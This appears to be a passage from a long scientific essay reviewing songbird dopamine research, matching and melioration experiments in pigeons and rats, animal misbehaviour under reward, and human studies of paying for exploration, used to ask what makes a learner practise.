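Premotor areas in the songbird's brain send the commands for each note. A loop runs from these areas through Area X, part of the basal ganglia, then through the thalamus and back. *A role for descending auditory cortical projections in songbird vocal learning* describes this loop as crucial for driving learned changes in song. Xiao and Roberts (2021) explain in *What Is the Role of Thalamostriatal Circuits in Learning Vocal Sequences?* that Area X receives input from the song areas of the forebrain, from the thalamus and from dopamine neurons in the midbrain. These dopamine neurons lie in the ventral tegmental area (VTA).

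Fee and Goldberg proposed in 2011 how this loop could learn from reward. A separate forebrain area adds small variations to an otherwise regular song. Suppose one of them makes the third note slightly sharp. Area X receives a copy of the variation and a signal marking the current moment in the song. A moment later, the activity of dopamine neurons indicates whether the result was better or worse than expected. If it was better, connections in Area X that link "third note" with "slightly sharp" become stronger. The next time the bird reaches the third note, Area X biases the variation towards sharp, and over time the premotor areas learn to produce the change themselves.

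This hypothesis concerns the performance choice. It requires an internal signal that grades the song and reaches Area X, which is one of the two signals in the solution Byrnes attributes to evolution. The other signal makes a bad singer want to practise. The hypothesis doesn't require that signal because it assumes the bird is already singing, so confirming every step would still leave the time choice unexplained.

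Later work suggests where the grade comes from. Chen, Puzerey and colleagues recorded from a lower part of the basal ganglia in singing birds and found neurons that responded to errors, to predicted errors and to the difference between the two. They conclude that this region learns what quality to expect and that the VTA passes the resulting prediction error to Area X, which adjusts the song.

The bird also needs something to compare his song with, which he can't inherit because each male copies a different tutor. In *Correctness is its own reward*, Gong, Duarte and colleagues (2025) built computer models of an auditory circuit that hears the tutor's song and learns to cancel it. Once trained, the circuit responds weakly to a correct song and strongly to mistakes. In the version that best matched recordings from adult finches, the learning took place in connections through inhibitory neurons.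 Gong and colleagues then used the circuit's error signal to train a simple reinforcement learner to reproduce recordings of adult songs, and it succeeded. If real birds work this way, experience sets the grading rule before most of the practice begins, and the rule can then stay fixed.

A signal of this kind gives the bird no reason to sing. Gong and colleagues expect an error-signalling neuron to stay at its resting level both when the song is right and when the bird is silent, so a bird that wanted only to avoid errors could do so by not singing.

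### Dopamine compares each syllable with recent ones

In 2016, Vikram Gadagkar, Jesse Goldberg and colleagues tested whether the dopamine neurons that project to Area X signal how well the bird sang. They recorded from these neurons in adult males singing alone, and played another sound over some renditions of a chosen syllable, so that the bird heard a mistake even though it had sung as usual. According to Kasdin and colleagues' summary, the neurons fell quiet after distorted syllables and fired more after undistorted ones.

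The second response is more informative because nothing unusual happened on those renditions. It makes sense if the neurons encode a reward prediction error. If an undistorted syllable is worth 1 and a distorted one 0, and the syllable is distorted half the time, as it was in later experiments with the same method, the bird expects 0.5. An undistorted syllable then gives an error of +0.5 and a distorted one −0.5.

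Kasdin and colleagues looked for the same signal in juveniles whose song had not been altered. They measured dopamine in Area X from day 61 to day 100 and followed 25 syllables in the six birds. For each rendition of a syllable, they calculated how close it came to the bird's adult version and compared this with the average of the previous 11 renditions. They compared the best tenth of each day's renditions with the worst tenth. About a quarter of a second after the syllable began, dopamine rose for the best renditions of 24 of the 25 syllables and fell for the worst renditions of all 25. The journal published an author correction to the paper in early 2026.

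Dopamine also predicted how the song would change. In each block of 150 renditions, Kasdin and colleagues identified the change in sound associated with the most dopamine. Over the next several hundred renditions, the song tended to change in that direction more than it would have by chance. When the direction of change shifted sharply, dopamine was related to the new direction, not the old one.

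This is still a correlation, and the measure of quality uses the bird's eventual song as the goal, so it can't show whether dopamine tracked similarity to the tutor's song. But experiments on adult birds support a causal role for dopamine. Kasdin and colleagues cite studies in which stimulating the dopamine inputs to Area X whenever a syllable was high in pitch led birds to raise its pitch, and disrupting these inputs made them worse at adjusting it.

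The comparison with recent renditions closely resembles the q − m signal that the song part received in the worked model. Like that signal, it can guide a singer at any skill level. But it averages about zero for beginners and experts alike, so it gives a bad singer no extra reason to practise. Some other part of the brain might track how good the song is and use that to decide whether to sing, but the dopamine recordings in Area X don't show whether this happens.

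### Separate pathways, or one that changes its tuning

In *Dopaminergic error signals retune to social feedback during courtship*, Roeser, Gadagkar and colleagues (2023) studied how dopamine responds when a bird has several needs at once. They deprived adult males of water and taught them to peck at a spout when a light came on. Pecking produced water 70 percent of the time. They also distorted the sound of one song syllable half the times a bird sang it, and sometimes introduced a female. Sensors measured dopamine either in Area X or in the medial striatum, which is not connected to the song circuit.

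If each need has its own pathway, Area X should carry signals about song and the medial striatum should carry signals about water. Distorting the song affected dopamine in all 19 recordings from Area X but in only two of the nine from the medial striatum, which largely fits this prediction. The response to water does not fit it, because it appeared in both regions.

That leaves the separation incomplete, since a drink could in principle reinforce whatever note the bird had just sung. But while the bird was singing alone, dopamine responded less to the water light in both regions and the bird was less likely to go for the water, which makes such reinforcement less likely.

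When a female was present, the dopamine response to song errors in Area X fell by more than half, from an average score of 7.4 to 3.4. Dopamine there now responded to the female's calls if she called while the male was singing, with an average response of 4.5, against 1.9 when he was silent. In the medial striatum, the response to her calls was about the same whether he sang or not. Recorded calls and knocking sounds played through a speaker had no reliable effect.

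The bird has separate pathways and also retunes them. The retuning bears on Byrnes's explanation because it shows that a brain doesn't need a dedicated pathway for every goal. The input to Area X can depend on how well the song meets the bird's own standard when he is alone, and largely on the female's reaction when she is there. The reward rule doesn't have to change, because one fixed rule can produce both signals if the state includes whether a female is present. But one signal can't reward two parts of the brain differently for the same song, and the distortion experiment shows that Area X and the medial striatum receive different signals about the same syllable.

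Byrnes's account, however, also needs a signal that grows stronger as the song gets worse and that reaches whatever allocates the bird's time. The medial striatum is a plausible place to look. The size of its response to the water light accounted for 54 percent of the variation in how often the birds went for the water across the four conditions (alone or with the female, singing or silent), compared with 28 percent for Area X. But the medial striatum barely responded when the song sounded bad.

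That is weak evidence against a need signal, because the birds were adults with finished songs and Roeser and colleagues looked for responses within 0.3 seconds of a single distorted syllable. A need signal might exist only in juveniles and change over weeks. So far, the evidence for separate signals supports a grade that only the song circuit receives, but it has very little bearing on whether birds get a reward for practising.

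### Whether dopamine makes the bird sing

Another pattern in Area X dopamine looks more promising. Roeser and colleagues found that the general dopamine level rises whenever the bird sings, whether alone or to a female. In 2025 Qi and colleagues reported that in juveniles dopamine rises during singing regardless of the song's quality, but also varies with quality. Kasdin and colleagues saw the general rise too, and subtracted it to isolate the part of the signal that varies with quality.

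A rise that doesn't depend on quality could reward the bird just for singing. It would then work like the constant in the worked model's q + 0.6 rule, and the real bird would also need something else to make him stop.

None of these measurements shows that the rise in dopamine has this effect. The rise comes after the bird starts singing, so it can't have started that song, though it might encourage the next one. Roeser and colleagues found no matching increase in dopamine neuron firing. Qi and colleagues trace part of the rise to premotor inputs to Area X, which can trigger dopamine release there. The rise may therefore be a by-product of the commands to sing, or it may prepare Area X to learn from the grade that follows.

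A further reason for doubt comes from a lesion study in *Sensory substitution reveals a manipulation bias*, which gave deaf birds a visual signal that depended on the pitch of a syllable. In five of these birds, the experimenters destroyed Area X on both sides of the brain. None of the five changed its pitch more than deaf birds that received no signal, but they all kept singing. On average, they sang 41 percent more songs in the last three days of the experiment than in the three days before it began. A bird without Area X can't be singing for dopamine released there. Five deaf birds are a small sample, though, and Area X might matter more for the drive to sing in juveniles.

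Xiao and Roberts (2026), in the preprint *Striatal Dopamine at Learned Sequence Boundaries Sustains Birdsong*, studied a briefer signal. An adult zebra finch repeats a motif, a fixed sequence of syllables lasting about a second, and dopamine in Area X peaks as each motif begins. Xiao and Roberts reanalysed Qi and colleagues' recordings of about 7,000 motifs from five juveniles and found that the peak came near the end of the motif at around nine weeks of age, then moved towards the beginning over the following four weeks.

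Schultz's monkeys showed the same kind of shift, from the juice to the light. For the bird, finishing a motif well might be the equivalent of the juice. If so, the peak at the start would reflect how much reward he expects from singing, and how he spends his time should depend on that expectation. Blocking the peak might then make him sing less.

Xiao and Roberts suppressed dopamine in Area X of 17 adult male songbirds. They made the birds' dopamine neurons sensitive to light, then shone light into Area X for a tenth of a second at the same point in the song each time. They did this for about 7,500 renditions per bird, over about nine days. Song deteriorated significantly in 7 of the 10 birds that received the light within the first or last fifth of the motif, and in 1 of the 7 that received it in the middle.

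The damage was severe and appeared slowly, often peaking after the light treatment had ended. Four of the eight affected birds gradually lost whole syllables. Stimulating dopamine near the motif boundaries in five other birds had no such effect.

The difference between the groups, 7 out of 10 birds against 1 out of 7, is weaker evidence than it may sound. Xiao and Roberts report a p-value of 0.036 from a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the expected direction. A two-sided test on the same numbers gives almost exactly 0.05. Their other analyses also suggest that the start of the motif is the sensitive moment, but those analyses use the same 17 birds.

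For the practice problem, the most interesting result is that the eight birds whose songs deteriorated still sang as often as before, and in bouts of the same length. As their songs got worse, singing should have become less attractive to them under the quality rule and more attractive under the need rule. They did begin to sing more introductory notes before the first motif, as if they had trouble starting the song.

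So the drive to sing probably doesn't depend on the burst of dopamine at the start of the motif, and in these adults it doesn't seem to depend much on how good the song is either. The second conclusion is weaker, because Xiao and Roberts could have missed a moderate change in singing rate with only eight birds, and they followed the birds for only about a week after the treatment. The birds also may not have heard their new songs as bad, if the treatment had altered the standard by which they judged themselves. The light lasted only a tenth of a second at a time, so it left most of the slower rise in dopamine intact.

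### A drive that builds up in silence

Kim and colleagues found that how much an adult male sings depends partly on how long he has been silent. They kept seven young adult males from singing by turning off the lights in the daytime, for either 30 minutes or five hours. After five hours of darkness, the birds started singing sooner and sang at almost twice their usual rate, returning to normal about an hour later. In a second experiment with ten birds and periods of up to ten hours, the effect grew steadily with the length of the silence. Physically preventing six birds from singing while the lights were on had a similar effect, so darkness itself wasn't the cause.

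This looks more like hunger than either of the song rules. The bird starts singing sooner, and he does so before he has heard a single note, so he can't be reacting to how bad he sounds. The effect resembles the energy store that set an imaginary bird's practice time, except that here a need builds up during silence and singing relieves it. A drive like this would get a beginner to practise however badly he sang, but would also let him stop to eat. It is similar to the hard-wired urge that Byrnes considered and set aside.

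The drive weakens with age. In five males aged about seven months to two and a half years, five hours of darkness had no more effect than 30 minutes. Older birds also sang less overall. A need rule could explain some of this decline if young adults still have a little to learn, but so could any process that reduces singing as birds mature.

How much the urge to sing builds up also varies between species. Kim, Mori and Kojima (2022), in *Effect of Darkness on Intrinsic Motivation for Undirected Singing in Bengalese Finch*, repeated the experiment with Bengalese finches, whose songs are longer and more variable, and found a much smaller effect. Many of these finches sang in the dark, which may have kept the urge from building up.

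Dopamine seems to play a part in this drive. Kim and colleagues (2021) used drugs to test which receptors affect how soon a bird sings after a period of silence, and concluded that dopamine regulates the urge through D2 receptors. *Contribution of Endocannabinoids to Intrinsic Motivation for Undirected Singing* reports that a drug acting on cannabinoid receptors also reduced the urge, so dopamine isn't the only chemical involved. The D2 result can be reconciled with the lesion study because dopamine reaches many regions besides Area X. Roeser and colleagues mention one pathway to a premotor song area that other researchers have linked to courtship singing, and suggest that the hypothalamus may help set the bird's priorities. The drive could lie in either place, or somewhere that nobody has yet recorded from.

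### What would test the need rule

Most of the experiments on the drive to sing used adults, which have already solved the practice problem. A direct test would take juveniles in the plastic-song stage, change how good their songs sound to them, and measure how they divide their time. For example, one could house a young male for a week in a cage where he can also work for food, and distort most of his syllables with noise. The need rule predicts that he will spend more time singing, and the quality rule predicts that he will spend less. If the urge to sing depends only on the time since he last sang, the distortion should make no difference. A second group would have to hear the same noise between songs, in case the noise is simply unpleasant.

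If the distorted birds did sing more, the next step would be to find the signal responsible. Some pathway outside Area X should be more active on days when the song sounds worse, and blocking it should reduce how much the bird practices without affecting how much he learns from each song. Blocking the grade in Area X should leave him singing just as much but without improving. Xiao and Roberts found roughly this second effect, in adults that had already learned a song.

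Testing the slow rise in dopamine requires a separate experiment that suppresses it but preserves the brief responses to good and bad syllables. If the slow rise rewards singing itself, the birds should gradually sing less over the following days and take longer to start after a period of silence.

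## Experiments on animals dividing time between rewarded activities

Songbird researchers have to infer what a young finch gets out of practising, but psychologists working with hungry pigeons and rats choose the rewards themselves. They can offer an animal two activities, decide how each is rewarded, and compare the animal's division of time with the one that would have earned it the most food.

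Most of these experiments use two kinds of reward schedule. A ratio schedule bases rewards on the number of responses. If a key (a small disc that the pigeon pecks) delivers food once every 25 pecks on average, a bird that pecks twice as fast gets food twice as often. On an interval schedule, food becomes available some time after the last delivery, for example 40 seconds on average, and the next peck collects it. Pecks during the wait produce no food.

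### The matching law

In 1961 Richard Herrnstein gave pigeons two keys, each on its own interval schedule, and varied how often each one paid. The birds divided their pecks in the same proportions as the food they got:

$$\frac{B_1}{B_1+B_2} = \frac{R_1}{R_1+R_2}$$

Under the matching law, a bird that gets 30 rewards an hour from the left key and 10 from the right makes 75 percent of its pecks on the left. If B is the number of pecks at a key and R is the number of rewards from it, then R₁/B₁ = R₂/B₂, so the average number of rewards per peck is the same on both keys.

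Researchers have since found matching in flies, mice, rats, monkeys and people, as Guo and Hermundstad recount in *Environmental dynamics impact whether matching is optimal* (2025). Animals often favour the better option a little less than the matching law predicts. When rewards are in a ratio of 3 to 1, for example, pecks are typically in a ratio of about 2.4 to 1.

Guo and Hermundstad's model shows when matching is a good idea. Suppose a bird pecks a key at random moments, p times a second on average, and the key takes T seconds on average to refill after each reward. The bird wastes pT pecks during each refill, so the chance that a peck pays is

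$$P = \frac{1}{1+pT}$$

The key yields pP rewards a second, and pecking slightly faster adds P² rewards per extra peck. At the best division, an extra peck must add the same reward on either key, because otherwise the bird could gain by moving pecks from one to the other. If both keys refill in this way, equal values of P² mean equal values of P, which is matching. Herrnstein's pigeons were therefore doing about as well as they could, at least for birds that peck at random moments.

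Suppose one of the keys is replaced with a ratio key, which rewards each peck with probability q. An extra peck on that key adds q rewards on average, so the best division has P² = q, whereas matching has P = q. If q is 1/25, T is 40 seconds and the bird pecks once a second in total, the best division puts 10 percent of the pecks on the interval key and yields 3.36 rewards a minute. Matching puts 60 percent there and yields 2.4 rewards a minute. The bird would get the same 2.4 by pecking only the ratio key, so a matching bird gains nothing from the interval key.

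The loss in this example is 29 percent of the available reward. *Utility Maximization and Melioration* (Herrnstein, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1993) reports that rats and pigeons typically lost between a quarter and a third in about half a dozen experiments of roughly this design. The paper compares the animals to someone with free caviar and hamburger who eats caviar until it is no more enjoyable than hamburger.

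### Melioration

Herrnstein and William Vaughan proposed in 1980 that an animal doesn't aim at matching but keeps shifting time towards whichever option currently gives more reward per minute spent on it. They called this process melioration. The shifting stops when the options give equal reward per minute, and *The active time model of concurrent choice* shows that this condition is the matching law written for time. The paper also points out that the theory doesn't specify how far back the animal looks when it judges an option's current rate of reward.

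Let x be the share of time the animal spends on option 1, and let r₁ and r₂ be what each option pays per minute spent on it. The total is x r₁ + (1 − x) r₂. If the animal increases x slightly, the total changes at the rate

$$(r_1 - r_2) + \big[x\,r_1' + (1-x)\,r_2'\big]$$

where r₁′ and r₂′ are the rates at which the two payments themselves change as x rises. A maximiser counts both parts. A meliorator counts only the difference r₁ − r₂ and ignores how its choices change what the options pay. Herrnstein and colleagues allow for animals in between by multiplying the ignored part by a weight μ, which is 0 for a pure meliorator and 1 for a maximiser.

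A short-sighted songbird makes the same omission when it compares practice with foraging.

Vaughan (1981), in *Melioration, matching, and maximization*, separated the two ways of choosing. How a pigeon divided its time between two keys in one period determined each key's reward rate in the next. The invented rates below, in rewards per hour spent on each key, put the bird in a similar position.

| Share of time on the right key | Left key pays | Right key pays | Overall |
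|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 50%, first condition | 50 | 30 | 40 |
| 50%, second condition | 30 | 50 | 40 |
| 80% | 20 | 20 | 20 |

The overall rate for each division of time is the same in both conditions, so a maximiser would spend 20 percent of its time on the right key in both. In the first condition, a meliorator that drifts towards the middle finds the left key better and returns to 20 percent. In the second, it finds the right key better and continues to 80 percent, where it earns a third as much as at 20 percent. Matching holds at both points, so an animal can obey the matching law and still earn the lower rate.

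In Vaughan's first condition, both theories predicted that the birds would spend between 12.5 and 25 percent of their time on the right key, and they did. In the second condition, melioration predicted between 75 and 87.5 percent. The three birds moved towards the right key, and their overall rate of reward dropped substantially.

The result has held up, although it came from only three pigeons. Bland, Cowie and colleagues (2018), in *Melioration revisited*, switched pigeons back and forth between such conditions, and most of the birds followed the locally better key each time. Silberberg and Ziriax (1985), in *Molecular Maximizing Characterizes Choice on Vaughan's (1981) Procedure*, proposed instead that the bird picks whichever key is more likely to produce a reward at that moment, without comparing rates over a longer stretch. This difference matters little for the practice problem, because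 such a bird also ignores the later effects of its choices.

Some experiments produce only partial melioration. In 1983 Leonard Green and others gave pigeons two keys on ratio schedules, with pecks on one key also counting towards a reward on the other. The birds overused the key that melioration favours, but stopped short of the point where both keys rewarded them equally.

### Short sight, or not knowing

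A common defence of matching is that it suits a changing world. Sugrue, Corrado and Newsome (2004) let monkeys choose between two coloured targets whose juice rewards changed without warning. The monkeys divided their choices according to the share of juice each colour had recently given, so they adjusted soon after each change. An animal that worked out the ideal division for one set of rewards might be slower to notice when that division no longer applied.

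Guo and Hermundstad's results only partly support this defence. They find that matching is the best policy in many environments where all the options refill in the same way. When the options refill in different ways, the best policy can differ from matching. For example, a worker might restock a shelf once it is empty, while a beehive recovers only if left alone. Fluctuating refill rates can make the best policy differ even more from matching, so change in itself doesn't make matching a good policy.

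Another explanation is that matching is a by-product of how brains learn. Loewenstein and Seung (2006) considered connections between neurons that change in proportion to the covariance between reward and neural activity. In one simple version,

$$\Delta W \propto (R - \bar R)\,A$$

where W is the strength of a connection, R the reward, R̄ the average reward, and A the activity that goes with choosing a particular option. Whenever an option pays more than average, its connections strengthen and the animal chooses it more. Learning stops, on average, only when every option the animal still uses pays the same average amount, and that is matching.

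This is a reward with a baseline subtracted, like the q − m signal in the worked model and the dopamine signal in the finch's Area X. It works for the notes of a song, because a note's quality shows up at once, but fails in Vaughan's experiment because it assigns each reward only to the choice just before it. The same rule could do better if the activity A left a trace for several minutes, so that later rewards also changed the connections behind earlier choices. The reward would still be one number from a fixed rule. Many other learning rules also end in matching, so we can't tell from behaviour alone which one the brain uses. *Spatial Generalization in Operant Learning*, for example, describes melioration as a rule for shifting towards options with above-average returns.

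People meliorate too, and studying them can help separate impatience from ignorance as causes. In a 1986 experiment that Herrnstein and colleagues describe, 17 people earned two cents each time they pressed either of two buttons, then had to wait. The wait was always two seconds shorter after button 1, but both waits grew longer the more often button 1 had been pressed in the last ten presses. Pressing only button 1 earned 67 percent as much as pressing only button 2. Nobody found the best strategy, and over 40 percent of the participants pressed button 1 at least nine times in ten.

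These figures would fit waits of four seconds when pressing only button 2 and six when pressing only button 1. Each press of button 1 would then save two seconds immediately and add 0.4 seconds to each of the next ten waits. Someone who knew this would prefer button 1 only if their discount factor were below about 0.87 per press, which would mean that money lost half its value to them with roughly every 25 seconds of delay. Hardly anyone is that impatient, so most participants had probably not worked out what the buttons did.

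Sims, Neth and colleagues (2013), in *Melioration as Rational Choice*, used a similar game in which one option always had the higher chance of paying, but choosing it reduced both options' later chances. They gave each participant's record of choices and rewards to an ideal statistical learner that started without a bias towards either option. Even that learner could conclude that melioration paid more in the long run, which suggests that the participants' mistake was a reasonable inference from what they had seen.

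People's evidence depended on the choices they had tried, though, and Sims and colleagues don't address whether people explored well. The best strategy shows its full advantage only after ten good choices in a row, and someone choosing at random makes ten in a row about once in a thousand attempts. A bird that gives up singing after a few bad songs has the same difficulty, since it never gets evidence that practice is worthwhile.

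Herrnstein and colleagues found that telling people exactly how to maximise their earnings reduced meliorating but didn't eliminate it, so ignorance isn't the whole explanation. Information can still make a large difference, even to a pigeon. In a 1995 experiment by Heyman and Tanz, a light showed whether the bird's recent choices had departed far enough from matching to make its pecks eligible for food. According to the summary in Behaviorist Book Club's *ABA Fundamentals*, the light let the experimenters train departures from matching "without any apparent limit", and the birds' choices followed the overall rate of reward. Like the counter for the imaginary bird with a time-share goal, the light added the relevant part of the past to the animal's current situation. The pigeons may not have become far-sighted, though, because pecks produced no food while the light was blue, which gave even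 a short-sighted bird an immediate reason to avoid it.

### Working less for a larger reward

An animal with only one source of food still has to divide its time between working for food and everything else. Economists would call the food earned per minute of work a wage. A higher wage has two opposing effects. The substitution effect increases work, because each minute of rest now means giving up more food. The income effect reduces work, because the animal gets more food for the same effort and so has less need for additional food.

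Suppose an extra unit of food is worth 1 − f/240 to a pigeon that has already eaten f units today, and a minute of rest is always worth 1. If pecking brings w units a minute, the bird should stop pecking when w(1 − f/240) falls to 1.

| Food per minute of pecking | Minutes of pecking | Food eaten |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 38 | 48 |
| 2 | 60 | 120 |
| 4 | 45 | 180 |
| 6 | 33 | 200 |

Up to a wage of 2, the substitution effect is larger than the income effect, so the bird works more as the wage rises. Above that, the income effect is larger, and the bird works less as the wage rises further.

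Green, Kagel and Battalio (1987) isolated the substitution effect in real pigeons. They halved each food delivery but added enough free food that a bird pecking at its old rate would eat as much as before. The birds pecked less and ate less. In the example, halving a wage of 4 and adding 90 free units cuts pecking from 45 minutes to 15. Without the free food, halving the wage would raise pecking to 60 minutes.

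Reinforcement learners maximise a plain sum of rewards, so they can't show an income effect if each unit of food counts as the same reward. The pigeon can still have a fixed reward rule if the rule depends on how hungry it is. A trainer who uses food as the reward doesn't control that rule, so doubling the food given for practice might reduce practice.

Electrical stimulation of certain brain areas is a reward that doesn't satiate animals, which is one reason researchers use it to study how animals work for rewards. In Solomon, Conover and Shizgal's *Valuation of opportunity costs by rats working for rewarding electrical brain stimulation* (2017), rats had to hold down a lever for a set total time to earn each burst of stimulation, giving up whatever else they could have done in that time. *Dopamine neurons do not constitute an obligatory stage* describes the usual model of such choices,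 in which the rat divides its time between work and leisure (grooming, exploring or resting) according to what each is worth. In this model, stronger stimulation or a shorter required time always increases work, because the model doesn't include satiation.

Yael Niv and colleagues (2007) turned the cost of time into a rule for how fast to work. An animal that takes τ seconds over an action pays an effort cost of C/τ, because hurrying is tiring, and loses R̄τ, where R̄ is the average reward it normally gets per second. The total is lowest at

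$$\tau = \sqrt{C/\bar R}$$

With C = 1, an animal that averages 0.25 units of reward a second should take 2 seconds over each action, and one that averages 1 unit should take 1 second. The average reward rate is how much reward the animal gives up for each second it spends on any action, including actions that have nothing to do with the reward. Niv and colleagues suggested that the slowly varying level of dopamine signals this average.

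Niyogi and colleagues applied the same idea to leisure in *Some Work and Some Play* (2014). Their model rat must accumulate a set amount of work time for each reward, but can rest whenever it likes. It chooses both what to do and for how long. A rest of τ seconds is worth the pleasure it brings minus R̄τ, the average reward the rat gives up in that time. The rat should therefore go back to work when another second of rest would bring less pleasure than the average reward per second.

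For a bird choosing between song and food, these effects oppose each other. Rich foraging raises the average reward, so the bird forgoes more reward for each hour it spends practicing song. But it also fills the bird sooner, after which further foraging adds little reward.

### The value of starting something

Sutlief, Walters and colleagues, in *The value of initiating a pursuit in temporal decision-making*, ask what an activity is worth at the moment an animal decides whether to begin it. They define its value as the immediate reward that would leave the animal's overall reward rate the same. Suppose the activity takes time t and pays r, and that between one opportunity and the next the animal spends time t₀ on other things, which pay ρ per minute. The value works out as

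$$V = (r - \rho t)\,\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

Suppose an activity yields a reward of 10 over 5 minutes, with 5 minutes between opportunities, and the animal otherwise gets 1 a minute. The activity is then worth (10 − 5) × 1/2 = 2.5. The 5 subtracted is the familiar opportunity cost, the reward the animal would otherwise have got in that time. The 1/2 reflects a second cost, which Sutlief and colleagues call apportionment, and here it arises because the activity takes up half of the animal's time.

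According to Sutlief and colleagues, animals are close to optimal when they decide whether to accept a single offer, but when they choose between two, they too often take a small reward that comes soon over a larger one that comes later. Sutlief and colleagues attribute this error to underestimating the time spent outside the activity, rather than to excessive discounting, the usual explanation. Suppose one option gives a reward of 2 after 2 seconds and another gives 4 after 8, with 10 unrewarded seconds between choices. The larger reward is better, at 0.22 per second against 0.17 for the smaller. An animal that treats the 10 seconds as 2 would estimate 0.4 for the larger and 0.5 for the smaller, and so take the smaller. The same mistake doesn't affect decisions about a single offer, because they only require comparing r/t with ρ, and it changes neither.

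An animal can therefore look impatient without discounting the future. Both r and t are constant in the formula, but practice changes r for every later performance. A beginner that used the formula would therefore forage, as it does under the quality rule.

### Behaviour that reward fails to train

Keller and Marian Breland trained animals for shows and advertisements. In *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (1961), they describe several that learned a trick and then got worse at it, although the food depended on doing it properly. A raccoon that had to drop two coins into a box kept rubbing them together instead. Pigs learned to carry large wooden coins to a piggy bank, but after some weeks began to drop them on the way, push them along with their snouts and toss them in the air. The pigs lost food by doing this, and making them hungrier didn't stop it. The Brelands noted that each species was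 reverting to what it naturally does with food.

Williams and Williams (1969) produced a simpler case. They lit a key for a few seconds and then gave the pigeon food, unless it pecked the key, which turned off the light and cancelled the food. Most of the birds went on pecking. A bird that pecks on a share p of the trials eats on the remaining 1 − p, so it would get the most food by never pecking. But pigeons tend to peck at things that signal food, whether or not pecking helps. If a bird stopped, food would follow the light every time, which would strengthen the tendency again. Larger meals might also strengthen it.

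Sara Shettleworth (1975) rewarded hungry golden hamsters with food for digging, scrabbling at the wall, rearing up, washing their faces, scratching themselves or scent-marking. Digging, scrabbling and rearing increased greatly, while the other three changed little. Hamsters do all six unprompted, so the difference wasn't due to inability. They already dig, scrabble and rear more when they expect food.

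These failures have a different cause from melioration, because the animal's behaviour depended partly on something other than the reward it had earned. Vaughan's pigeons went wherever the immediate reward was higher, so an experimenter could have moved them back by changing the reward for each key. In the experiments of the Brelands, Williams and Williams, and Shettleworth, the right behaviour already had the better immediate reward. Making the animal more far-sighted wouldn't have helped, and neither would a reward with several components or a rule that changed over time.

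Such tendencies could help a designer as well as cause problems, as with the finches' urge to sing after a silence. An animal whose actions depended entirely on reward would be easier to train but harder to keep from giving up too soon.

### Rats that slowed down to learn

Masís, Chapman and colleagues (2023), in *Strategically managing learning during perceptual decision making*, found that rats do something very like giving up reward now in order to learn, though the evidence on melioration might suggest that animals can't. They trained 26 rats to lick a port on the left or right depending on which of two objects appeared on a screen. A correct answer brought water and a wrong one brought a delay. Looking for longer makes an answer more accurate but leaves time for fewer answers.

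A beginner can't tell the objects apart and is right half the time however long it looks. To get the most water per minute, it should guess as fast as it can. But in Masís and colleagues' model, it also learns by looking. If D is the time it spends deciding and D₀ is the rest of each trial, then at the start

$$\text{reward rate} \approx \frac{1/2}{D + D_0} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{learning speed} \propto \frac{D}{D + D_0}$$

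With D₀ = 4 seconds, deciding for 1 second instead of a quarter of a second reduces reward by 15 percent and makes learning 3.4 times as fast.

The rats started slowly and sped up as they improved. At first, one rat that Masís and colleagues describe in detail gave up over 20 percent of the reward rate available to it, and the average over all 26 rats followed the same pattern. By the end of training, more than half of the rats were collecting over 99 percent of the reward their eyesight allowed. In simulations, a learner that always maximised its immediate reward rate kept a high error rate for a long time and collected less reward in total. Learners that started slowly got 99 percent of the total reward that perfect planning would have achieved, without knowing how long the task would last.

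Early slowness could be accidental, so Masís and colleagues tested whether it speeds up learning. They gave 12 trained rats a new pair of objects and required seven of them to answer more slowly than their own previous average and five to answer faster. The slow group learned faster. It earned less water at first but overtook the fast group halfway through, though its lead in total water by the end was not statistically significant. Yawata, Makino and Ikegaya (2018), in *Answering hastily retards learning*, had already found that among 22 rats left to respond at their own pace, the quicker ones needed more sessions to learn a different task.

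Masís and colleagues then tested whether rats slow down only when there is something to learn. They showed new visible objects to 16 trained rats, and invisible or nearly invisible objects to another eight. The rats with visible objects slowed down for many sessions and returned to their normal speed once they had learned. The other rats slowed down only in the first half of the first session, then became faster than they had been before the objects changed. A fixed habit of answering slowly can't explain this difference.

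Masís and colleagues take this as a sign that rats control their own learning, but the rats need not have foreseen the extra water. An animal that finds learning rewarding in itself would also slow down for a new object, speed up after mastering it, and soon lose interest in a blank screen. An animal with a built-in habit of inspecting unfamiliar things while they seem informative would do the same. Any of these three explanations would count against the claim that animals always take the highest immediate reward, but the rats would be far-sighted only if they had foreseen the extra water.

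The rats also gave up fairly little reward to learn. A rat that decides slowly still gets water on about half its trials while it learns, whereas the beginner in the worked model had to give up 80 percent of its immediate reward and leave the activity that fed it to practise singing.

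## Experiments on workers, students and people choosing what to learn

Masís and colleagues' rats gave up some water at first and learned faster, but they couldn't report whether they had expected to learn faster. People can read a payment rule before they start and explain their choices afterwards. An experimenter can therefore give several groups the same task, change only the payment rule, and see which group puts effort into learning.

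### Paying only for late results

The closest human test of the practice problem is a computer game about a lemonade stand. Ederer and Manso (2013), in *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, asked participants at a Harvard laboratory to run the stand for 20 periods in a session of about an hour. In each period they chose a location, a price, a colour and the amounts of sugar and lemon, then learned their profit. They also received a letter from the previous manager, who had done well selling sour, expensive green lemonade in the business district and had never tried anywhere else. The most profitable choice was cheap, sweet pink lemonade at the school. But anyone who moved there had to make large changes to at least two other choices to earn as much as before, so exploring could easily reduce profits at first.

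Ederer and Manso randomly assigned 144 people to three payment rules. The flat-wage group got 50 francs of game currency (50 cents) a period. The profit-share group got half of its profits from all 20 periods. The late-pay group got nothing for the first ten periods and half of its profits from the last ten. This last rule is a simple version of the contract in Manso's theory.

| Payment rule | Choices outside the business district, first ten periods | Ended at the school | Final-period profit (francs) | Average profit (francs) |
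|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat wage | 60% | 60% | 120 | 102 |
| Share of all profits | 51% | 40% | 111 | 96 |
| Share of late profits only | 82% | Over 80% | 140 | 111 |

The late-pay group explored most and finished best, as Manso's theory predicts. People on a flat wage could also explore without losing pay, but they took less care. They spent 24 seconds on each decision, compared with 30 or 31 in the other groups, and only 55 percent of them kept careful records of what they tried, compared with 82 percent of the late-pay group. They also kept changing their recipes in the second half, when they had less time left to use what they learned.

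The profit-share group did worst, although its members would have taken home about $11.10 instead of $9.60 if they had behaved like the late-pay group and raised their average profit from 96 francs to 111. Impatience can't explain this, because everyone was paid at the end of the session. Exploring didn't cost money on average either, since profits in the first ten periods were similar in all three groups. A far-sighted learner that maximised its average return would therefore have explored under both profit rules, if it had known what exploring was likely to bring.

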